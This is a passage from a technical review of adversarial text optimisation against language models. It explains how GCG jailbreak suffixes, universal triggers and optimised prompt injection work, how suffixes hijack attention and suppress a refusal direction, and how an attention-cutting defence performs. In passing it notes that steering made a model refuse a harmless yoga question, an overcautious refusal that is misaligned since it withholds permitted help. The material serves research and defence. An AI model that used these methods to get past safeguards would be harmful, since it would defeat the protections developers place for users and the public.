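Researchers have also used optimisation to find short strings of text that make language models give a chosen answer, and others that make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. They have traced part of what these strings do inside a model, which they have rarely done for noise in pictures.

### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted universal perturbations to text. Their universal trigger is one fixed string of tokens that produces a chosen prediction when the attacker adds it to any input from a collection. The search starts from a filler string, such as one word repeated. Each token enters the model as a vector e, so the gradient gives an estimate of what would happen if the attacker replaced it with a token whose vector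 is e′:

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

Here L is the average loss for the chosen prediction over a batch of inputs. The attacker computes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, tests the most promising replacements on the model, and repeats.

One of their targets was a classifier that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It normally classified about 89% of the pairs correctly when the second sentence did follow. When the researchers put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, it classified 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. The trigger therefore used a pattern that the classifier had learned from its data, as Ilyas and colleagues propose image noise does, although people can read this pattern.

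Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a nonsensical six-token trigger. After the trigger, GPT-2 wrote an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 texts. One of the six tokens named a racial group, but that token alone produced such statements in only 2% of texts. Wallace and colleagues targeted a kind of content rather than exact words, so this is a looser form of injection than the exact-sentence attack on LLaVA.

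Triggers of this kind still work on some systems. *FlipJev* (2026) describes universal suffixes for models that choose between fixed answers, found using only the probabilities the models assign to those answers. The suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), whereas a neutral note changed none. They depended on particular words in a particular order and did not work as instructions to the model. No altered version changed more than 4% of the decisions.

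### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG to find jailbreaks automatically. The attacker leaves the harmful request q as it is and looks for a suffix s that minimises

L(s) = −log p(y | q, s)

where y is an agreeing first phrase, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. This is the loss that attackers use to make a picture produce a phrase, with a suffix in place of the change to the picture. As in the image jailbreak on LLaVA, the model has to supply the rest of the answer itself.

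The target restates the request to rule out suffixes that change the subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix could produce it by, for example, telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

The search repeats a short loop:

1. For every position in the suffix, use the gradient to shortlist tokens that look likely to lower the loss.
2. Pick a random selection of these swaps, each of which changes one token.
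3. Run the model on each candidate to measure its actual loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

The attacker needs the third step because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a token swap is a large jump to a different vector. An older method, AutoPrompt, fixed one position in advance and tested swaps only there. GCG compares swaps across all positions with the same amount of computing. This raised the success rate from 25% to 88% in tests of making the open model Vicuna-7B write an exact harmful sentence.

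To make a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests, and if necessary for several models. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others:

| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentence | 88% | 57% |
| Compliance, separate suffix for each request | 99% | 56% |
| Compliance with new requests, one universal suffix | 98% | 84% |

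On Llama-2, the universal suffix worked better on new requests than the separate suffixes did on the requests they were optimised for. Optimising on several requests may steer the search away from strings that produce the agreeing phrase but no real answer.

Zou and colleagues then tested suffixes optimised on open models against commercial ones. They tried several suffixes on each request and counted it as a success if any worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% without a suffix. All three models are long out of date.

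Other researchers have reported lower success rates for GCG. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published rates on Llama-2-7B ranging from 88% down to 23.7%. The range is partly due to differences in what was measured. The 88% is for a universal suffix tested on the same 25 requests used to optimise it, while Zou and colleagues' rate for separate suffixes was 56%. In *Sockpuppetting*'s own experiments, GCG did about as well as the plain request on Gemma and Llama 3.1, although the paper's version of the search sometimes stopped early.

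### How a suffix dominates the end of the prompt

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked for what separates strong suffixes from weak ones. They ran GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, for 300 requests. These searches gave them 1,200 suffixes, including strings saved from intermediate steps. They combined each suffix with 741 harmful instructions, which made nearly 900,000 prompts. An automatic classifier graded the replies from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

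Each search used only one request, but most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of instructions a suffix works on its universality.

The suffixes did more than make the model start its reply by agreeing. Even when the researchers wrote an agreeing first phrase into the reply themselves, the model complied more often if the prompt contained a GCG suffix than if it contained meaningless filler. The one-phrase images of Rahmatullaev and colleagues had a similar effect on Llama and Qwen.

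To find this effect inside the model, Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the flow of information. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark where one ends and the other begins. These tokens come after the suffix, so attention can copy information from the suffix into their residual streams. Researchers can block a particular route by setting the attention along it to zero.

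The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and cut one route at a time. Cutting the route from the suffix to the closing markers stopped nearly every attack, while cutting the route from the suffix to the start of the reply only occasionally did. They then supplied the agreeing phrase and cut the route to the markers again. For most suffixes, this still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, so the route carries more than the instruction to begin with "Sure".

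A second experiment tested whether this route is enough for a jailbreak. The researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same instruction. For each pair, they recorded what attention added at the closing markers in the successful attack and copied it into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Most of the suffix's effect is therefore complete before the model writes its first word.

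The next question is how much of the information at the markers comes from the suffix. At the last marker, the attention output y in a given layer is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token. If y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the dominance score of that group is

D_T = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖²

The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suffix contributes (3, 0), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 1). The total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The suffix scores 12/20 = 0.6, the request 2/20 = 0.1 and the rest 6/20 = 0.3. A group whose contribution points against the total gets a negative score.

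Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, forceful but harmless instructions, and handwritten jailbreaks. They tested each kind on the same 30 harmful requests. The GCG suffixes' average dominance score over the upper half of the layers was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds. In some layers, the suffix supplied almost all of the attention output and the harmful request almost none.

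Random text of similar length doesn't dominate the closing markers this way, so the effect comes from the optimisation, not from the text being odd.

### Dominance, universality and a defence

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to be more universal. In a sample of 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20 (1 would mean that both measures rank the suffixes identically). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, it was 0.62 at layer 21. The relationship also held when the researchers measured dominance only in attacks that the model refused, so successful attacks alone don't explain it.

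A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but dominance alone doesn't guarantee that a suffix will work widely. Some of the suffixes come from different steps of the same search and may be similar, which makes the estimate less certain than it would be with 350 independent suffixes.

To test more than correlation, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search so that it also rewarded attention from the closing markers to the suffix. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. The small gain on Qwen may mean that ordinary GCG already finds dominant suffixes for that model.

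They also tried the reverse as a defence. While the model reads a prompt, the defence finds the 1% of attention links from the user's text to the closing markers that carry the most attention, and cuts them to a tenth of their strength. It doesn't need to know which part of the prompt is a suffix, and it requires no training. The researchers tested it on 1,500 attack prompts per model and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

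| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The researchers selected the prompts so that 60% of them would succeed on each model. The starting rate is therefore the same for all three and doesn't measure how vulnerable each one is. The defence cut the success rate by more than half on every model, with a small loss of accuracy. But the attackers in this test had optimised their suffixes for the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the defence could include it in the search, perhaps by spreading the suffix's influence over many weaker links. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't report trying this.

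### The refusal direction

Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes at the closing markers, but not what it contributes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely answer, based on a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

They recorded each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the tokens between the instruction and the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

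To test whether the models use the direction, they removed it from every activation. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, then each activation x becomes

x − (r · x) r

which leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and with the direction removed they complied with many of them. Adding the direction had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

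These interventions show whether the model uses the feature, a question that experiments on noise in pictures mostly leave open. Arditi and colleagues then tested whether a suffix changes the feature's activation. They ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat in three versions: alone, with one GCG-style suffix optimised for the model, and with random suffixes of the same length. The final activation pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the instructions alone and with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it was much like the activation for a harmless instruction.

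Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally take information from the harmful instruction. When the suffix was added, they took it from the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. This study covered one suffix on one small model, and Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured the same pattern across hundreds of suffixes.

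The two studies suggest how the suffix works. Just before it replies, the model uses attention to collect information about the request. The suffix attracts that attention, so little information about the harmful content gets through and the refusal signal stays weak. The model can still answer the request because each token of the reply can attend to the request directly.

### Adding a concept or blocking one

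On this account, a suffix only keeps the model from refusing, by blocking a concept. The harmful content comes from the attacker's plain-language request. The suffix would therefore be a much more limited form of steering than noise that implants a concept of the attacker's choice.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and tried every suffix on requests other than the one used to make it. For each pair of suffix and request, they measured how far the suffix moved the activation away from the refusal direction, which they call the push, and how far it moved it at right angles to that direction.

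The push strongly predicted success on every model. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 1B and by about 35 on Llama 2 7B. Movement at right angles also predicted success when the researchers considered it alone. When they combined the measures, movement at right angles made a smaller difference, and larger movement went with more success on two models and less on the other two.

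Similarly, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that certain tokens in a suffix suppress features linked to refusal, with an effect like that of switching off features for harmfulness.

Three results don't fit a pure blocking account. The clearest is a comparison in the paper by Arditi and colleagues, who removed the refusal direction permanently by editing the models' weights and compared this with GCG suffixes made for each request. The models ran with their default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message:

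| Model | Success with the direction removed | Success with GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 36.0% |

On the Qwen models, the suffixes did no better than removing one direction, as one would expect if removing it is all they do. On Llama-2 they did better, and on the largest version they worked eight times as often. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and without that prompt, removing the direction worked on 61% to 80% of requests. With the prompt, something other than this direction apparently also keeps Llama-2 from complying, and the suffixes can overcome at least part of it.

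Ball and colleagues also changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2. Rewarding the push away from refusal raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and rewarding movement at right angles to that push raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. The difference between the two gains means little, because the second comparison rests on only 29 and 53 successes, each out of 2,000 attempts, and both higher figures are the best of six settings. Still, if the suffixes worked only by blocking refusal, rewarding unrelated movement shouldn't help at all.

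The third result comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested whether an optimised string could make Vicuna write an exact sentence. The string was the entire prompt, with no request in plain language, and it succeeded 88% of the time. Blocking refusal can't explain this, because the string also had to supply the content. Neither Arditi and colleagues nor Ben-Tov and colleagues examined strings of this kind.

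There is also some evidence that ordinary suffixes activate particular features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the SAE features that different suffixes activate most strongly. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text, so the searches seem to converge on similar features. This doesn't show that the features cause compliance, because they could just be responding to the kinds of tokens that GCG tends to choose. Researchers would need to switch the features off to find out. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) argues that suffixes may contain meaningful features, and that features taken from harmless data can also work as attacks.

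The knockout experiments can't show whether the attack needs to block the refusal direction. Cutting the route from the suffix to the closing markers removes anything the suffix adds there, but it also restores the model's attention to the request. A better test would keep the suffix and restore only the refusal direction to its normal strength. If the model then refused, blocking that direction would be necessary for the attack. If it still complied, the suffix must also work in some other way.

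It is also uncertain what the suffix blocks. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal, since they found it by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful but fail to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in some layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this gap.

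*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, and SAEs revealed a core of features shared by all 11. A suffix that weakens this core could work on many kinds of request, which might help explain universality.

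The evidence so far supports blocking as the main way suffixes get small open models to comply with a plain request. Other mechanisms may also contribute, and at least one must when a string produces an exact sentence by itself.

### Suffixes on current models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides some of the most recent figures for larger models. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The attacker's instruction was in plain language, with nonsense tokens found by GCG before and after it. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the action, for example by sending a message.

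GCG worked in about 24% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, the small open model used in the search. The researchers then tried attacks that had worked at least once on this model on others. Larger Qwen3 models carried out the action in 22% to 36% of attempts. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 7.7% for universal attacks and 1.9% for those made for a single task. Newer models have since replaced all of these commercial systems. The test measured whether an agent follows a stranger's instruction, not whether a chat model refuses a harmful request, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

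Even on the small model, nonsense was less effective than readable attacks written by another language model. Hofer and colleagues generated these with TAP, a method in which the attacking model improves its attacks after seeing the target's replies. TAP doesn't need access to the target's weights, and it succeeded in 45% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and almost 5% on GPT-5. In part of the Qwen tests, choosing token swaps at random and testing them worked about as well as choosing them with gradients. Access to the weights may therefore matter less to an attacker than the ability to test many candidates.

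Evaluations of newer models focus on attacks that adapt to the target's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining successes and that fixed disguises of the request almost never work. This is indirect evidence that an optimised suffix copied from another model would also do badly, because it is a fixed input.

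FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, and the estimated costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

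These results cover the subjects that developers protect most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A model that resists attacks on the most dangerous requests may still be easy to jailbreak on others.

The low success rates on commercial models show that suffixes made on small open models rarely work there. Effective suffixes may still exist, but outsiders can't use GCG to search for them because the models' weights are secret. Developers could run GCG on their own models, but the published results for the newest ones don't report such a test separately. Search methods keep improving for anyone who has the weights. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI-run research produced attack algorithms that outperform earlier versions of GCG.

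## Nonsense prompts that do the work of ordinary ones

The optimised string that made Vicuna write an exact sentence, without any request in plain language, had to supply the content as well. Harmless prompts make it easier to study how gibberish does this, because the model has no reason to refuse them. Several groups have searched for garbled text that gets the same response as an ordinary prompt, and they disagree about how meaningless this text is.

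### Evil twins

An evil twin is a prompt that looks like nonsense but makes a language model respond much as it would to a particular readable prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Prompts have evil twins*. One of their readable prompts is "Name two ways to aerate soil", and its twin is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the researchers compare the probabilities of all possible answers. If p* is the readable prompt, p is the garbled one and d is an answer, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

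KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ_d P(d | p*) × log [P(d | p*) / P(d | p)]

It is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability. It grows as the garbled prompt makes the original's usual answers less likely.

Suppose that a model's whole vocabulary is "yes" and "no" and that it answers with one word. The readable prompt gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and the garbled prompt gives it 60%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

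0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.092

A garbled prompt that gave "yes" only a 20% chance would have a divergence of 0.83. Divergence adds up over a reply, so fifty independent words at 0.092 each would total about 4.6.

A real model has too many possible answers to add up, so Melamed and colleagues had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each readable prompt, then used GCG to look for the prompt that made those answers most likely. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same answers and guessed the prompt. Its guess for the soil prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4, while the twin's was 3.7. The divergence penalises any difference in the wording of the answers, so even a good paraphrase can score badly, and the twin's lower divergence doesn't mean that it expresses the request better.

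The search also worked better when it started from readable text. Over 100 prompts, twins beat GPT-4's guess 54% of the time when the search started from arbitrary tokens and 92% of the time when it started from the guess. Some of the readable words in a twin may be left over from the guess. In the paper's five opening examples, the twin with the lowest divergence (1.6) repeats the words "data model for a driver on a" from the original prompt.

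The twins also worked on other models. When GPT-4 judged how faithfully the replies answered the original prompts, it gave its top mark to 71 of 100 replies from Vicuna-7B, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 75 from Gemini Pro. A string that relied on quirks in Vicuna's weights would be unlikely to transfer this well, so the twins probably work at least partly through phrases such as "aerate soil", which most language models can recognise.

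### Which tokens carry the effect

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that its twins would be easier to read. They kept only twins with a divergence of at most 10, which left 532 to 1,156 per open model.

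To measure a token's influence, they removed it and calculated the divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. One token usually had far more influence than the rest, in readable prompts as well as in twins. The first pair below comes from the story model and the second from Pythia-1.4B:

| Prompt | Most influential token | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop (14.80) | Tom (7.65) | played (2.13) |
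| Its twin, which includes "Bee", "goat" and "Tom" | full stop (16.23) | Bee (2.75) | dancers (0.74) |
| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop (4.00) | Construct (2.04) | book (1.74) |
| Its twin, which includes "books" and "URL" | "?)." (3.68) | URL (2.65) | ":**" (0.77) |

Punctuation was the most common type of top-ranked token, while nouns made up the largest share of tokens overall. A full stop's influence probably has little to do with the prompt's topic. Without it, the model is likely to continue the sentence rather than start a new one, which changes the rest of its output. The topic has to come from the other tokens, which each have a smaller effect.

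Twins also use rarer tokens than readable prompts do. The researchers used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each kind of prompt uses its tokens. It is 1 if every token appears equally often and lower if a few tokens dominate, as "the" and "of" do in English. For Pythia, it was 0.93 for the twins and 0.80 for the readable prompts, and for the story model it was 0.90 and 0.71.

Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may give the search a stronger signal because the model has had less training on them. A simpler possible explanation is that most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores rarity will pick many of them anyway.

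Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied the roles of individual tokens more closely in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They optimised ten-token prompts to make a model produce an exact continuation, typically about eight tokens long. Their main results come from 208 successful prompts for Pythia-6.9B, and they found similar patterns in five other models with up to 12 billion weights.

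Of these prompts, 73% had at least one token that could be deleted without changing the continuation. The shortened prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The last token could almost never be removed, and it often formed a natural phrase with the first word of the continuation.

The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens were fillers, which had to be present but could be almost anything. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

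This helps to explain a result from a 2023 study by Melamed and colleagues. They replaced single tokens with a special token that stands for an unknown word, which generally disrupted twins more than it disrupted readable prompts. They had expected the strange-looking tokens to be disposable, but the result seemed to show that every garbled token matters. However, a token can be necessary as filler without having a specific meaning, and the special token may just be a poor filler.

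Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which tokens mattered. The four researchers looked at each prompt together with its continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the unmarked ones. Someone who saw only the prompt would find this harder.

Token order also matters. Shuffling a twin's tokens almost always destroyed the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place. Shuffling readable prompts had the same effect, and the researchers could delete about 61% of the tokens in readable prompts without changing the continuation. Much of what makes twins look strange may therefore reflect how language models process any text.

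### Different activations, similar answers

*Unnatural language processing* (2023) proposes that language models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for nonsense prompts. Melamed, McCabe and Huang's experiments on activations only partly support this idea.

The researchers recorded the activation at each prompt's last token and selected the few entries whose averages differed most between twins and readable prompts. Probes trained on those entries distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. Accuracy was close to chance when the researchers compared readable prompts with other readable prompts or with random ones. The result for random prompts is odd, because random text should be at least as unusual for a model as a twin is, and it makes it hard to know what the probes detect. The researchers suggest using such probes to flag jailbreaks, but the twins in this study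 imitated ordinary prompts rather than jailbreaks.

To find out whether the models use these entries, Melamed and colleagues set them to zero in one layer at a time and checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. This changed the predictions more than zeroing random entries did. In most layers, however, it disrupted readable prompts about as much as twins, although the researchers had expected twins to be more sensitive. The entries that reveal a twin therefore affect the model's predictions, but they don't appear to matter only for nonsense prompts.

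At every layer, they also used the model's final step to convert the last token's activation into next-token probabilities, then calculated the divergence between the two prompts in each pair. In models trained to follow instructions, the divergence started small, grew in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last few. In models without this training, it tended to be larger from the start but also fell at the end.

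The rejoining is expected, since the researchers kept only twins that led to similar outputs. The gap in the middle layers is more informative because it suggests that two prompts can have the same effect without producing closely matching internal activity. An attacker who wants a particular answer may not need to activate the same features as the readable request.

### Unnatural languages

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for garbled versions of sentences that a model can translate back into the originals. They shuffled the words of a sentence and inserted exclamation marks. They then used a method based on GCG to swap tokens, maximizing the probability that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B would reconstruct the sentence.

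They used the results as background text for questions in plain English. One set of questions was about invented people and companies, so that models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy maths problems. The table compares the optimised text with the original and with the shuffled text that the search started from:

| Background text | Facts, models used in the search | Facts, five other models | Maths, models used in the search | Maths, five other models |
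|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Shuffled | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Optimised | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

The optimised text worked much better than the shuffled words, including on GPT-4o. It is also less strange than the paper's title implies. The garbled version of a sentence about the share price of "GoldMine Inc." still contains "price", "20%", "Inc." and "GoldMine". When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, removing those from the original sentence tended to change the model's final activation most.

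They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. Llama-3-8B then scored 54.7% on a collection of benchmarks, compared with 55.7% after training on readable instructions. But it scored 51.6% after training on blank instructions, so the answers alone provided most of the benefit. The garbled instructions made more difference to Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with them and 63.1% with blank ones.

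### The dispute over DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI introduced in 2022, usually produced gibberish when it put text in pictures. Daras and Dimakis (2022) argued in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that some of this gibberish had a consistent meaning.

Daras and Dimakis asked DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used nonsense words from the subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another phrase produced insects and other pests in about half the pictures, and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that many strings gave random pictures and that finding reliable ones took a lot of experimenting. They suspected that CLIP's text encoder, which DALL-E 2 used to process prompts, placed the bird phrase close to the word "bird", but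 they couldn't check because they had no access to the model's internals.

As Sankaran (2022) reported in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange 'secret language,' research suggests*, the analyst Benjamin Hilton objected that the phrases lost their meanings in longer prompts. When Hilton added "3d render" to the insect phrase, DALL-E 2 produced sea-related pictures. Hilton thought most of the results looked like random noise, but accepted that the bird phrase had some connection to birds, which it produced every time. Daras replied with a new example, "tiboer", which produced sports in about four pictures out of ten.

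The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* raised two further problems. People had picked the published pictures from a larger set of outputs, and DALL-E 2 always draws something, even when the prompt is meaningless. A fair test would count how often random gibberish produces pictures that seem to share a theme.

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offered the best explanation for the bird phrase, "Apoploe vesrreaitais". CLIP's tokeniser splits the phrase into pieces that overlap with those of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families. Millière argued that this overlap might account for at least part of the effect.

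Millière then built new words on this principle. "Uccoisegeljaros", which combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, made DALL-E 2 draw birds. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies on DALL-E 2 but mushrooms on the smaller DALL-E mini. Other invented words had no meaningful parts and depended on their general look. "Woldenbüchel" produced a German or Austrian village, and "vacyloraxin" was meant to resemble the name of a medicine. Millière shows sample pictures without success rates, but the examples show that nonsense prompts can work without a secret language. The model had learned associations with parts and styles of words, many of which someone who knows the relevant languages could also recognise.

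### Leftover words and hidden patterns

Most of the intended meaning in these prompts probably comes from recognisable words and fragments. In Duan and colleagues' tests on the five other models, shuffled words alone achieved about two thirds of the optimised text's accuracy on facts and half on maths. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that deleting parts of ordinary example prompts can leave gibberish that performs nearly as well as the best methods, and all of that gibberish comes from readable text. *Unnatural language processing* describes a nonsense prompt that worked better than a human one at getting a model to name continents, but even that prompt includes the word "Antarctica".

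The search's changes produced the rest of the accuracy in Duan and colleagues' tests. Some of the added tokens may have a meaning that only models detect, but the search could also have put the original words in a more helpful order. In another experiment, models trained on garbled maths problems solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, while models trained on the readable versions solved 20.6% of them. The garbling therefore has regularities that a model can learn, although part of what it learns may just be which tokens to ignore.

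Text can also influence a model through associations that have little to do with its apparent subject. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions unrelated to the task. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks with these prompts, and 68.0% with prompts that another method had optimised for each task. Similar prompts made models favour the first answer in a list without telling them to, but the researchers had asked for prompts about being first, so a trace of the intended meaning remained.

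Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, offer a reason why optimised prompts look like gibberish even when they depend on ordinary associations. GCG rewards a prompt q only for making the answer a likely, and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones. Their method looks for prompts with a high value of

log P(a | q) + log P(q)

where the second term is larger for text that the model itself considers natural. On a small Llama model, this produced far more fluent questions that made the answers only slightly less likely than the real questions did. For these trivia questions, at least, gibberish was not necessary for the effect.

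To isolate meaning that only a model can find, researchers would have to ban the original words from the search, along with their synonyms, translations and fragments. Duan and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the search could not start from the original words or add them. They say the results were much worse but give no figures.

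## Inputs written to switch a chosen feature on or off

Most searches for noise and nonsense text optimize for a chosen output, and the model's features change in whatever way produces it. Someone who has the weights can instead optimize for the activation of a particular feature. Researchers first did this to learn what features respond to, but the same kind of search works as an attack. It can switch many features on or off by changing a single word, though this may not change what the model does.

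### Feature visualisation in images and text

To visualise a feature of an image model, a researcher starts from an arbitrary picture and changes it until the feature is as active as possible. If f(u) is the feature's strength for picture u, the search looks for the picture with the highest value of

f(u) − λR(u)

where R(u) is a penalty for unnatural pictures and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty might, for example, grow with the differences between neighbouring pixels. With a suitable penalty, the result often contains shapes that a person can recognise. Without one, it usually looks like static or a harsh, high-contrast pattern, because thousands of small, unrelated colour changes can raise the feature faster than drawing an object would. If the search has to stay close to an existing photograph instead, it produces an adversarial picture.

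Tokens can't change in small steps, which long kept researchers from applying this technique to text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) extends GCG into a method called evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO). For a prompt t of n tokens, EPO maximises

f(t) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The second term is higher when the model can better predict each token from the ones before it. EPO works on several prompts at once, each with its own λ. The results range from fluent prompts that activate the feature weakly to strange ones that activate it strongly. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a variant that keeps the tokens with the highest activation and uses another language model to rewrite the rest as fluent text.

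In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) compared their search method of the same name with GCG, EPO and BEAST on 486 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. BEAST uses no gradients and builds a prompt by repeatedly adding likely tokens and keeping the best candidates. ADAPT starts in a similar way and then swaps tokens as GCG does. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6% and than BEAST on 84.0%.

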